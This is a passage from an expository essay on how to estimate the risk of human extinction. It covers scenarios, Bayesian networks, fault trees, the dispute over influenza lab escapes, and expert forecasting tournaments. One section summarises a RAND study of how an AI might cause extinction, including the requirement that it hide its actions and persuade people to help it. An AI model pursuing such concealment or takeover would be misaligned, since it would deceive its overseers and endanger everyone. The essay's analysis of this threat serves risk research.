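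Other participants received a tree from which the researchers had removed three main branches, so that the causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems". Judging by the answers to the full tree, the share assigned to "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Car mechanics, who repair such faults for a living, were also insensitive to the missing branches. When the researchers split one branch into two, people gave the pair more weight than the single branch, as support theory would later predict.

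An equally large error would matter a good deal in the invented example above. Suppose the listed routes to extinction have a total probability of 1.2%. An assessor who thinks the list misses 14% of extinction futures will put the total risk at 1.4%, but if the list misses 47%, the total is 2.3%. The error may not be the same size for extinction as for cars, but there is little reason to expect it to be smaller. A mechanic who has seen hundreds of cars that would not start can learn from faults that were not on the list, while people assessing human extinction have no past cases to learn from.

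Granger Morgan and David Keith applied these findings to energy forecasting in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008). Governments and companies need projections of energy use that reach decades ahead, but past projections had been systematically overconfident. Analysts often tried to convey the uncertainty with a few detailed storylines, usually without probabilities. Morgan and Keith argued that this tends to make the overconfidence worse, because adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable to most people and makes it harder for them to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. Readers then consider too narrow a range of futures.

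Their criticism of energy scenarios also applies to extinction scenarios. Energy analysts offer a set of storylines to span the plausible range, whereas someone writing an extinction scenario usually wants to show that one route exists. The problem arises when the scenario is used to estimate a probability. People tend to overestimate the probability of the listed routes because they are described in vivid detail, and to underestimate the residual probability of all other routes because those are hard to imagine. These errors push the total in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger for extinction. Starting with broad classes of routes, and writing detailed stories only to check whether each class is possible, should reduce the overestimate but does little to correct the underestimate.

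### What scenarios are good for

The Istanbul result may also support the use of scenarios. The forecasters who considered only the suspension of relations may have given it too low a probability because they could not think of a cause. People may dismiss an event altogether if they cannot imagine how it could happen, and a scenario can correct that.

David Manheim encountered this problem when he interviewed infectious disease specialists as part of a project on major biological risks, which also included a literature review. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the work. Manheim did not publish the interviews, but Beard and colleagues describe them. He asked about a natural infectious disease that kills a billion people. The experts had little practice thinking about probabilities, and they tended to reject the question because they doubted that such a disease could ever occur.

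Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic and challenged the experts to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. He then asked them to work through a scenario and describe in general terms what such a disease would have to be like. After this, they gave useful answers and agreed with each other reasonably well. One expert still called the event utterly impossible, but now gave a reason that others could examine, which was that public health measures would always stop such a pandemic in time.

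The interviews are weak evidence that scenarios make estimates more accurate. Manheim had argued with the experts before they answered, so their agreement may partly reflect his own views, and no comparison group answered without a scenario. A billion deaths would leave about seven-eighths of humanity alive, and an expert who can reason about that outcome may have nothing useful to say about extinction. The experts refused to let Manheim quote them because they feared that publicly discussing such extreme events would hurt their reputations. Some of their original reluctance may therefore have been social, so a confidential conversation might have helped even without a scenario.

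Scenarios can also identify the questions that a probability estimate has to answer. Tonn and MacGregor divide their story into three blocks of events. In the first, the human population falls severely within a few years. In the second, civilisation and technology regress and the population shrinks further. In the third, global environmental changes overwhelm the remaining people, who are not prepared for them, and the last one dies of asphyxiation. With B₁, B₂ and B₃ for the three blocks, the probability of the whole sequence is

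P(B₁) × P(B₂ | B₁) × P(B₃ | B₁ and B₂).

If each factor were 10%, the sequence would have a probability of 0.1%. Most research on catastrophes concerns the first factor, but the story shows that the other two matter just as much. Estimating them requires different knowledge, such as how well a small population could keep its technology going. Dividing the story into factors is also the first stage of coding it as variables for a Bayesian network. Tonn and MacGregor's abstract gives no probability for any of the blocks, and the story would be just as useful if its probability were close to zero.

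Other authors value scenarios as a way to prepare. *Human extinction scenario frameworks* (Lopes et al., 2009) defends speculation about extinction as a way of learning how to change before a catastrophe. Safety engineers use scenarios mainly to find dangers. Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed risk assessment techniques from safety-critical industries for companies that build advanced AI. They list scenario analysis among the techniques for identifying risks, and group the techniques for analysing risks separately.

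### RAND's study of extinction risk from AI

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study that used scenarios but deliberately gave no probability. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but his team doubted that such figures help anyone make policy or reduce the risk. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician instead tried to refute the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing scenario would be enough to refute it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried.

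The team examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world, and that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction because people would move, to the poles if necessary. They could not rule out extinction through disease or a deliberate effort to heat the planet far beyond ordinary climate change, though either would be immensely difficult to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

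The study's most useful result for estimating probabilities is a list of four things an AI would need to do. It would have to acquire the objective of causing extinction, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating after society had collapsed. The team concluded that an AI that failed to do any one of these would not succeed. If that is right, the probability of extinction by these routes cannot be higher than the probability of the least likely requirement. For example, someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI will ever acquire the objective of causing extinction can put the probability of such an extinction at no more than 5%, without estimating the other three.

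This limit applies only to the routes the team studied. Vermeer mentions that some people expect a superintelligent AI to use nanotechnology, which was not among the three threats. Any such route belongs to the residual, and requirements drawn from three kinds of attack may not apply to it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Readers could easily mistake that for a low estimate of the total risk, but the study was not designed to estimate the total.

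Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. Like the food stockpiles discussed earlier, these measures help against several dangers, so they are attractive even without a precise estimate. He also argues against halting AI development, saying that people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". The lack of a probability matters more here, because giving up those benefits might be foolish if the risk were one in a million but sensible if it were one in ten, and a government cannot determine from the scenarios alone which is closer to the truth.

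## How a Bayesian network calculates a risk from its parts

One can multiply the probabilities of Tonn and MacGregor's three blocks because each block happens only if the one before it has happened. Most dangers, however, can unfold in several ways. After a catastrophe, governments may or may not cooperate and a second disaster may or may not follow, and the survivors' chances depend on which combination occurs. A Bayesian network includes all the combinations in one calculation.

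### Nodes, arrows and tables

In the diagram, each variable is a node. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists the node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has only a prior.

Here is an example with invented numbers. It has four variables, each of which is either true or false:

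- S is a long loss of sunlight this century, after a nuclear war or a huge eruption. Its probability is 10%.
- C is that food cooperation holds, so that countries go on trading and sharing what they can grow. Given S, its probability is 50%.
- D is a second disaster, such as a pandemic, while food is short. Its probability is 5% if cooperation holds and 30% if it fails.
- X is extinction by the end of the century.

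The arrows run from S to C, from C to D, and from S, C and D to X. They cannot form a loop, so a modeller who wants to represent feedback has to repeat the variables for each time period.

The probability of any complete combination of states is the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

In the example this is P(S) × P(C | S) × P(D | C) × P(X | S, C, D). The third factor includes C but not S because no arrow runs from S to D. By leaving that arrow out, the modeller assumes that once we know whether cooperation held, also knowing whether sunlight was lost would not change the probability of a second disaster. Leaving out arrows also makes large networks manageable. Twenty true-or-false variables have more than a million combinations of states, but if none has more than three parents, their tables need at most 160 probabilities.

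To find the probability of extinction, one adds up the combinations that include it. In this example extinction has probability 0 without S, so only four combinations matter:

| Cooperation | Second disaster | Probability of the combination, given S | Probability of extinction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | No | 47.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Holds | Yes | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.0025% |
| Fails | No | 35% | 0.1% | 0.035% |
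| Fails | Yes | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |

The products add up to 0.3375%. Multiplying by the 10% chance of S gives an extinction risk of 0.034%, or about 1 in 3,000.

Suppose an analyst instead treats the second disaster as independent of cooperation and uses its average probability, 17.5%, in every row. The probability of the worst combination then falls from 15% to 8.75%, and the total risk falls to 0.0225%. The dependence raises the risk by half, even though the average probability of each disaster is the same in both calculations, because a second disaster is most likely in the situation where it would be most deadly.

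### Updating on an observation

The same tables also work in the other direction. Suppose the loss of sunlight has happened, which by itself raises the risk of extinction to 0.34%. An analyst then learns of a second disaster but doesn't know whether cooperation has failed. A second disaster occurs in 17.5% of cases, and 15 of those 17.5 percentage points come from the row where cooperation has failed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has failed is therefore 15/17.5, or 86%, up from 50%. The risk of extinction rises to 1.7%. If the analyst had treated cooperation and the second disaster as independent, the probability of failure would have stayed at 50% and the estimated risk would have been 1.05%.

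### Fault trees as networks

Safety engineers had a simpler diagram long before anyone proposed networks for extinction. A fault tree works back from a failure, the top event, through AND and OR gates to its basic causes. If two independent causes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, an AND gate gives p₁ × p₂, and an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A small tree in De Persis, Bosque and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks*, has four causes with probabilities of 2%, 5%, 5% and 10%. The top event happens if either of the first two occurs, or if the last two both occur, so its probability is

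1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.10) = 7.4%.

The arithmetic is easy because the basic causes are independent, which Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, call the method's major weak point. They give a simple procedure for turning any fault tree into a network:

1. Make each basic cause a node without parents. If the same cause appears in several places in the tree, make only one node for it.
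2. Make each gate a node, with arrows from its inputs.
3. For an AND gate, fill the table with a probability of 1 where all the parents are true and 0 everywhere else. For an OR gate, enter 1 wherever at least one parent is true.

*Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees* (Bobbio and colleagues, 2001) showed that after a fault tree is converted into a Bayesian network, engineers can still calculate everything they normally calculate from the tree. The modeller can then relax the tree's assumptions one at a time.

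Portinale and Bobbio's example is an industrial controller that processes a signal through three parallel channels and takes a majority vote. After 400,000 hours of operation, it has a 22% probability of having failed. A fault tree gives that number too, but a Bayesian network also shows engineers how likely each part is to be broken, given that the controller has failed. Without knowing whether the controller has failed, they would give the voting device a 2.6% probability of being broken. A broken voter always stops the system, so once the controller is known to have failed, that probability rises to 2.6/22, or 11.8%. For each processor, it rises from 17.5% to 38.4%. The ranking of the parts can also change. The output units start out slightly more reliable than the input units, but after a system failure they are more likely to be broken, at 20.4% against 17.2%, because the input side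 has more backup.

A network can also represent common causes of failure. The controller needs only one of its two power supplies, each of which has a 12.6% probability of failing. If they fail independently, the probability of losing both is 1.6%. An invented 1% chance of a power surge that destroys both raises that probability to 2.6%. In the diagram, the surge is one extra node with an arrow to each supply. Wars and economic crises could be common causes in extinction risk, since either might weaken several of humanity's defences at once.

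Finally, a gate can give its output a probability between 0 and 1. Portinale and Bobbio imagine a third power supply, shared with other systems and available 30% of the time. If both of the usual supplies failed, the controller would then have a 70% probability of stopping. Few possible causes of extinction are certain to kill everyone, so a model of extinction will need many tables with intermediate probabilities like this one.

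### How many numbers a network needs

Someone has to fill in the table for each node, and a node with k true-or-false parents needs a probability for each of the 2^k combinations of parent states. With three parents that is 8 probabilities, but with ten it is 1,024, which is too many for a panel of experts to estimate carefully for a single node.

The usual shortcut is the noisy-OR. The modeller gives each cause i one number, qᵢ, the probability that it would produce the effect if it were the only cause present. A further number, the leak term l, is the probability of the effect when none of the listed causes is present. The probability of the effect is then

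1 − (1 − l) × the product of (1 − qᵢ) over the causes that are present.

A node with ten parents now needs only 11 numbers, but the modeller has to assume that any one cause can be enough to produce the effect, that each cause succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that no cause strengthens another.

That last assumption suits a machine with separate faults better than it suits extinction. In the sunlight example, failed cooperation alone gives a 0.1% chance of extinction, and so does a second disaster alone. With both, a noisy-OR would give a chance of 1 − 0.999², or 0.2%, whereas the full table gives 2%. The total risk would then be 0.0067%, a fifth of the correct figure. Anyone who thinks disasters are most dangerous in combination should therefore fill in the full table for the final node and use the shortcut only where causes act separately.

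### Errors in the diagram

A wrong diagram can mislead even when every number in it is reasonable. Suppose an analyst leaves cooperation out of the example and asks an expert for the risk of extinction after a loss of sunlight and a second disaster. The right answer is 1.7%, because a second disaster suggests that cooperation has failed. An expert who thinks of cooperation as an even chance will answer 1.05%. If the expert makes the same assumption for the case without a second disaster, the total comes to 0.0225%, the same underestimate as before. A reviewer would find the error harder to spot this time, because nobody has written down a false assumption of independence.

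The example also covers only routes to extinction that begin with a loss of sunlight, so its 0.034% is the contribution of that one class of scenarios. An estimate of the residual discussed in the previous section has to come from another source.

An arrow that points the wrong way is even harder to detect. The second disaster may cause cooperation to fail, in which case the arrow should run from D to C. A modeller can choose tables for this reversed network that reproduce every probability in the original, including the 0.034%, so data on how often the events occur together cannot distinguish the two networks. However, they give different results when somebody intervenes. If failed cooperation leads to second disasters, guaranteeing cooperation lowers the probability of a second disaster from 17.5% to 5% and leaves an extinction risk of 0.0005%. If second disasters cause cooperation to fail,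 guaranteeing cooperation leaves the probability of a second disaster at 17.5% and the extinction risk at 0.0018%, more than three times as high. A funder choosing between programmes therefore needs the arrows to point the right way, and the modeller has to work out their direction from knowledge of how the events work.

### When priors outweigh the data

The work of De Persis and colleagues illustrates how much a modeller's priors can matter. They studied the European Space Agency's Automated Transfer Vehicle, a cargo ship for the International Space Station that was meant to burn up over the South Pacific after its mission. The danger was that an explosion during re-entry might scatter debris over land. Their fault tree has 11 basic causes joined only by OR gates.

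In one test they gave each of the 11 causes a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally credible. Each cause then has an average probability of 50%, and since any one of them is enough to cause an explosion, the average probability of an explosion is 1 − 0.5¹¹, or 99.95%. Priors that seem to express ignorance about each cause therefore make an explosion almost certain. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the causes and how the network combines them. Three causes would give 87.5%, and 11 causes joined by an AND gate, which requires all of them, would give 0.05%.

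Enough data would correct this, but only five vehicles flew, and all five re-entered without exploding. By Bayes' rule, these flights reduce the average probability for each cause from 1/2 to 1/7, which still leaves a probability of explosion of 1 − (6/7)¹¹, or 82%.

The published updates are much lower than this and appear to contain an error. De Persis and colleagues report an average of 0.269 after a single simulated re-entry, but even a safe one should reduce the figure only to about 0.99. The printed sampling formula takes its steps in log-odds and seems to lack the correction that this change of scale requires. The same problem probably affects their main result. The engineers' own judgements gave a prior of 17%, which falls to 10% after five safe flights in the paper. Applying Bayes' rule to the published prior gives between 16% and 17%. Five successes are very little evidence against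 a 17% risk, since they would happen about 40% of the time at that risk.

Bayesian networks work better for hazards with long records. Beard and colleagues cite a network by Li and colleagues (2010) for catastrophic flooding in China, which has happened often enough for a modeller to check predictions against past floods. For extinction, the result will depend mostly on the priors, so a modeller should at least calculate the probability they imply for the final outcome before adding any evidence, since a figure like 0.9995 would show that something was wrong.

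### The laboratory-escape dispute

Experts can also disagree so strongly about the inputs that the calculation doesn't settle how large the risk is. This happened with the two-step model behind the conflicting estimates for modified influenza viruses, mentioned in the first section.

For the first step, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) uses American records of 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at high-containment laboratories, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. It puts the chance that an infection would spread globally at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory does such research.

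Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same records and applied them to his own laboratory in Rotterdam. None of the four infections involved a virus, so he took the rate to be below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He then reduced the risk for each of the laboratory's precautions:

| Reason | Fouchier's reduction |
|---|---|
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment and trained staff working in pairs | 10 times |
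| Vaccination of the staff | about 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times |
| Less virus shed by a vaccinated and treated worker | 100 times |
| Quarantine after possible exposure | 100 times |
| A virus adapted to ferrets, not to people | 2 times |

He concluded that in a laboratory with ten workers, an infection that spread would occur less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates for a laboratory of that size differ by a factor of more than 30 million.

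In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 arbitrary and objected that Fouchier had no data for the 100-fold benefit of quarantine. They thought vaccines and drugs together would make a worker shed 5 to 8 times less virus, not 100 times less. They also said he was counting some protection twice, because many of the workers in the original records were already vaccinated or received prompt treatment. Finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is weak evidence of a very low rate, because by a standard statistical rule (divide 3 by the number of laboratory-years) the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, close to the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby had used.

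Their most important objection is that the safeguards can fail together. Drugs and quarantine help only if someone notices the infection, and vaccinating Fouchier's staff does not protect a person in another building. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of containment believing it was harmless.

A network would represent this with one more node, for whether anyone notices the infection. If Fouchier's two factors of 100 are correct and the chance of spread starts at 5%, it falls to 0.0005% when the staff notice every infection. But if 10% of infections go unnoticed (an invented figure) and still have the full 5% chance of spreading, the average chance is about 0.5%. That is a thousand times higher than the result of simply multiplying the safeguards' effects, and further improvements to quarantine would hardly reduce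 it.

Lipsitch and Inglesby make the stronger argument about structure. Fouchier is right that an average over American laboratories may not describe an unusually careful one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that such a laboratory deserves some credit for its extra precautions. But they count infections only at laboratories of one safety level and divide by the years worked at laboratories of three levels, which makes their rate too low. They also say that better containment might make their estimate too high.

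A later and far more detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific gave a narrower range but did not resolve the dispute. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% risk per year, for the whole United States, that an accident in this research would cause a pandemic. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) examines how much regular testing of staff would reduce the risk of escape.

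### Sensitivity analysis

When people disagree about inputs, it helps to know which disagreements matter. In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes one input at a time and recalculates the result. Here is the sunlight example, where the risk was 0.034%, with each input first halved and then doubled:

| Input | Original value | Risk if halved | Risk if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of sunlight | 10% | 0.017% | 0.068% |
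| Cooperation fails | 50% | 0.017% | 0.067% |
| Second disaster if cooperation fails | 30% | 0.020% | 0.062% |
| Second disaster if cooperation holds | 5% | 0.034% | 0.034% |
| Extinction if cooperation fails and a second disaster follows | 2% | 0.019% | 0.064% |
| Extinction if cooperation fails without a second disaster | 0.1% | 0.032% | 0.037% |
| Extinction if cooperation holds despite a second disaster | 0.1% | 0.034% | 0.034% |

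The estimated risk depends mostly on four of the seven inputs, so an analyst with a few hours of an expert's time should spend them on those four.

Changing one input at a time understates the total uncertainty, since several could be wrong at once. Halving all four important inputs gives a risk of 0.003%, and doubling them all gives 0.49%, more than 150 times as much. Beard and colleagues warn against multiplying ranges in this way, because several extreme values will rarely coincide. A fairer method is to draw each input at random from its plausible range, recalculate the risk thousands of times and report the spread of results. But the warning applies only if the errors are unrelated. If one pessimistic expert supplied all four numbers, they may well all be too high.

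### The value of information

An input can have a large effect on the result and still not be worth studying. The value of information is how much learning something before a decision improves that decision on average. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two programmes. The first halves the chance that cooperation fails, which lowers the extinction risk by 0.017 percentage points. The second deals with an unrelated hazard and lowers the risk by 0.010 percentage points. On these figures, the funder should choose the first.

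Suppose the 2% chance of extinction in the worst case is an average of two equally credible views, 0.2% and 3.8%. If the lower figure is right, the cooperation programme lowers the risk by 0.003 points, and the funder should have chosen the second programme. If the higher figure is right, the cooperation programme lowers the risk by 0.030 points. A study that showed which figure is right would let the funder choose the better programme in either case, for an average reduction of 0.020 points. That is about 0.003 points more than the funder would expect without the study, a gain it can compare with the study's cost. But if the second programme lowered the risk by only 0.002 points, the cooperation programme would be better on either view, so the study could not change the decision and would have no value for it.

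The European Space Agency filmed the first cargo ship's re-entry from aircraft, at considerable cost. De Persis and colleagues concluded that such a campaign would add little to an estimate of the explosion risk. Because the fault tree contains only OR gates, a re-entry without an explosion already proves that none of the 11 causes occurred, and the engineers expected about 83% of re-entries to be safe. Detailed observation has other uses, such as measuring the fragments.

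This reasoning depends on the OR gates but not on the faulty updates. With AND gates, a ship could land safely even though one of its parts had failed, and only the camera footage would show how close it had come to exploding. Extinction is probably more like the AND case, since several things would have to go wrong together. We may therefore learn more from a detailed study of a near miss than from recording another year of humanity's survival.

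## How experts are asked for the numbers

The sunlight example needed seven probabilities, and historical records could help with one or two at most. An analyst has to ask experts for the rest. The answers depend at least as much on which experts the analyst chooses as on how the analyst asks them.

### From one person's answer to a panel

The simplest procedure is to ask an expert directly for an estimate. This takes very little time, but unless the expert also gives reasons, nobody can tell which evidence influenced the estimate. Beard and colleagues warn that overconfidence and confirmation bias are especially serious problems when people attach their names to an estimate. They also note that audiences often accept a well-known person's estimate more readily than a group estimate that includes it.

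The Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, uses a panel:

1. A facilitator sends every member the same questions, and the members answer separately and give reasons.
2. The facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and reasons without names.
3. Anyone whose answer is far from the others has to justify it.
4. The members revise their answers, and the facilitator may run further rounds.

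Answers in a Delphi study are anonymous, so a famous member's view carries no extra weight. But members are usually meant to converge, and some may move their answers towards the middle only to avoid spoiling the agreement. When Beard and colleagues wrote in 2020, researchers had used Delphi to quantify many kinds of risk, but not existential risk.

Existential risk researchers helped to develop a newer procedure, the IDEA protocol, which does not aim at consensus. Its name stands for its four steps:

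1. Investigate. Each person studies the question and privately gives a first estimate, usually a lowest and a highest plausible value before a best guess.
2. Discuss. The participants see each other's estimates and argue about them directly.
3. Estimate. Everyone gives a second answer, again in private.
4. Aggregate. The organiser pools the second answers by a formula.

Organisers ask for the lowest and highest values first because people who start from a best guess tend to give too narrow a range around it. For extinction, IDEA seems a better choice than Delphi, because Delphi may hide disagreement that remains among well-informed people after a thorough argument. A decision-maker should know about any such disagreement.

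### Cooke's classical model

Both procedures can treat every member's final answer equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test:

1. The analyst prepares test questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or can soon find them out, and the experts do not.
2. For each quantity, in the test and in the real study, the expert gives three values. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.
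3. The analyst works out a calibration score from the test, and an information score from how narrow the expert's ranges are.
4. The expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and call the shares observed in n test questions s₁ to s₄. The analyst calculates

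2n × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

which is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad by chance. A standard statistical table, for the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, gives that probability approximately.

Here are two invented experts who each answered 20 test questions. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth would fall outside the 5% to 95% range twice on average. For both experts, the misses are split evenly between high and low, and the true values inside the range are split evenly above and below the expert's middle value.

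| Expert | Truth outside the range | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 96% |
| Confident | 8 of 20 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 4% |

The confident expert's ranges are far more informative, but this adds little to the expert's weight, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of a hundred or more and information scores usually differ much less. Several studies have found that weighting experts by Cooke's method gives better predictions than a simple average.

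### Why a test may not find the right people

To use Cooke's model for extinction, an analyst needs test questions that identify people who are good at judging extinction risk. Beard and colleagues doubt that such questions exist. An analyst could test AI experts on milestones due next year, but there is no obvious way to find out how skill at those forecasts relates to skill at forecasts for the end of the century.

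Even with ideal test events, it would take many of them to show which expert forecasts better. Suppose one expert puts extinction at 1% and another at 6%, and an analyst finds independent events to which they also give 1% and 6%. Each event that fails to happen favours the lower forecaster by a factor of 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05. The analyst would need 58 such events, none of which happened, to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1. There are not that many events that resemble extinction closely enough to be relevant.

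Other ways of weighting experts avoid the test but have their own problems. Experts can rate each other's reliability, though Beard and colleagues think such ratings often mean little. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts for the same estimate of future sea-level rise twice, two years apart, without letting them consult their first answers. An analyst could give more weight to the experts who were consistent, but this would penalise any who changed their answers because of new evidence.

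### Asking for conditional probabilities

A direct estimate needs one answer, while a network needs one for every row of every table. Many rows describe situations that nobody has seen. In the sunlight example, experts have to judge how likely humanity is to die out if sunlight has dimmed, countries have stopped sharing food and a pandemic has begun.

Few people know enough to fill in every table, so analysts can give each one to experts on that part of the problem. Those experts must all use the same definitions. A crop scientist might take "cooperation fails" to mean that a few countries ban food exports, while an epidemiologist might take it to mean war. Multiplying their answers would give a number that fits neither situation.

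Several methods make the tables easier to fill in. In ranking, the expert puts the rows in order from least to most dangerous, then chooses numbers that follow that order. In pairwise comparison, the expert takes two causes at a time and judges which matters more and by how much. Ten causes make 45 pairs, which is more than the analyst needs, but the extra answers reveal inconsistencies. For example, someone who says that war matters twice as much as disease, and disease twice as much as drought, should also say that war matters four times as much as drought.

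Interpolation saves the most work. The expert gives probabilities only for the best and worst rows of the table, and a formula fills in the other rows using the weight of each parent node. A node with ten true-or-false parents needs two probabilities and ten weights instead of 1,024 probabilities.

The formula can badly distort the result, though. In the sunlight example, the probability of extinction was 0 in the best row and 2% in the worst. Simple interpolation with equal weights puts both middle rows at 1%, where the full table had 0.1%, and doubles the total risk to 0.068%. Interpolating by equal ratios would have matched the table's 0.1% if the expert had put the best row at 0.005% instead of 0. An analyst who doesn't have the full table can't know which formula suits it, so it is worth asking the expert for at least one middle row directly.

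People also confuse a conditional probability with its reverse. In the example, the probability of a second disaster if cooperation has failed is 30%, but the probability that cooperation has failed if there is a second disaster is 86%. If an expert entered 86% in the table instead of 30%, the estimated extinction risk would rise from 0.034% to 0.087%.

Experiments on how well people judge dependence are mildly encouraging. In two experiments published in 2000, Robert Clemen, Gregory Fischer and Robert Winkler compared six ways of asking people how strongly two quantities are related. Asking directly for the correlation, a number between −1 and 1, produced more accurate answers than the indirect methods, and people found it easier. However, those answers could be checked against data, while judgments about extinction can't be. A correlation also measures only how closely two dangers go together,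 and how much deadlier they are in combination may matter more for extinction.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose research director is Ezra Karger, applied several of these ideas to extinction in its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the stages:

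1. Participants made their own forecasts.
2. They joined online groups, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate and revision.
4. The merged groups saw the forecasts and discussions of other groups and could revise once more.

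The tournament's organisers could not reward anyone for correctly forecasting extinction, because nobody would be alive to be paid. They instead promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts well and writing persuasive explanations. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The forecasting site Metaculus has the same problem with its question on human extinction, and asks users to answer in good faith.

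These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction also included a fall in the population to below 5,000.

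According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. As ratios, the gaps in their extinction forecasts are almost the same, about 8 to 1 for AI and 7 to 1 for nuclear war.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about worse outcomes. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and the median expert gave 10.25%. But when Clancy converted the forecasts about advanced biotechnology into yearly risks, the experts' estimate of extinction risk was 140 times the superforecasters'. Both groups could draw on past pandemics to judge the smaller disaster, but neither had anything comparable for extinction.

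Four months of debate barely narrowed the gap between participants' forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Those participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

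Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, they described arguing in written threads, often waiting more than a week for feedback, in teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. The tournament can't show which explanation is right, because no group debated in person. Even people who follow Bayes' rule may still disagree if they have different views of what the evidence would look like under each hypothesis.

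The institute looked more closely at AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study of 22 people. The worried participants, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Both sides searched for events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds, but again neither side changed its view much. They expected one of the best of these events to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

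The two groups disagreed far less about a longer period. The sceptics' median probability that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, including harms short of extinction, was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon AI could cause a disaster. This also explains why short-term events do little to resolve it, since a sceptic who expects a disaster in three hundred years and a worried expert who expects one in thirty can make similar forecasts for 2030.

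From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also experimented with "conditional trees", a method of generating forecasting questions, in a case study on the risks of advanced AI. Such a question is useful if its answer would change the probability of the final outcome.

### What short-range accuracy shows

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

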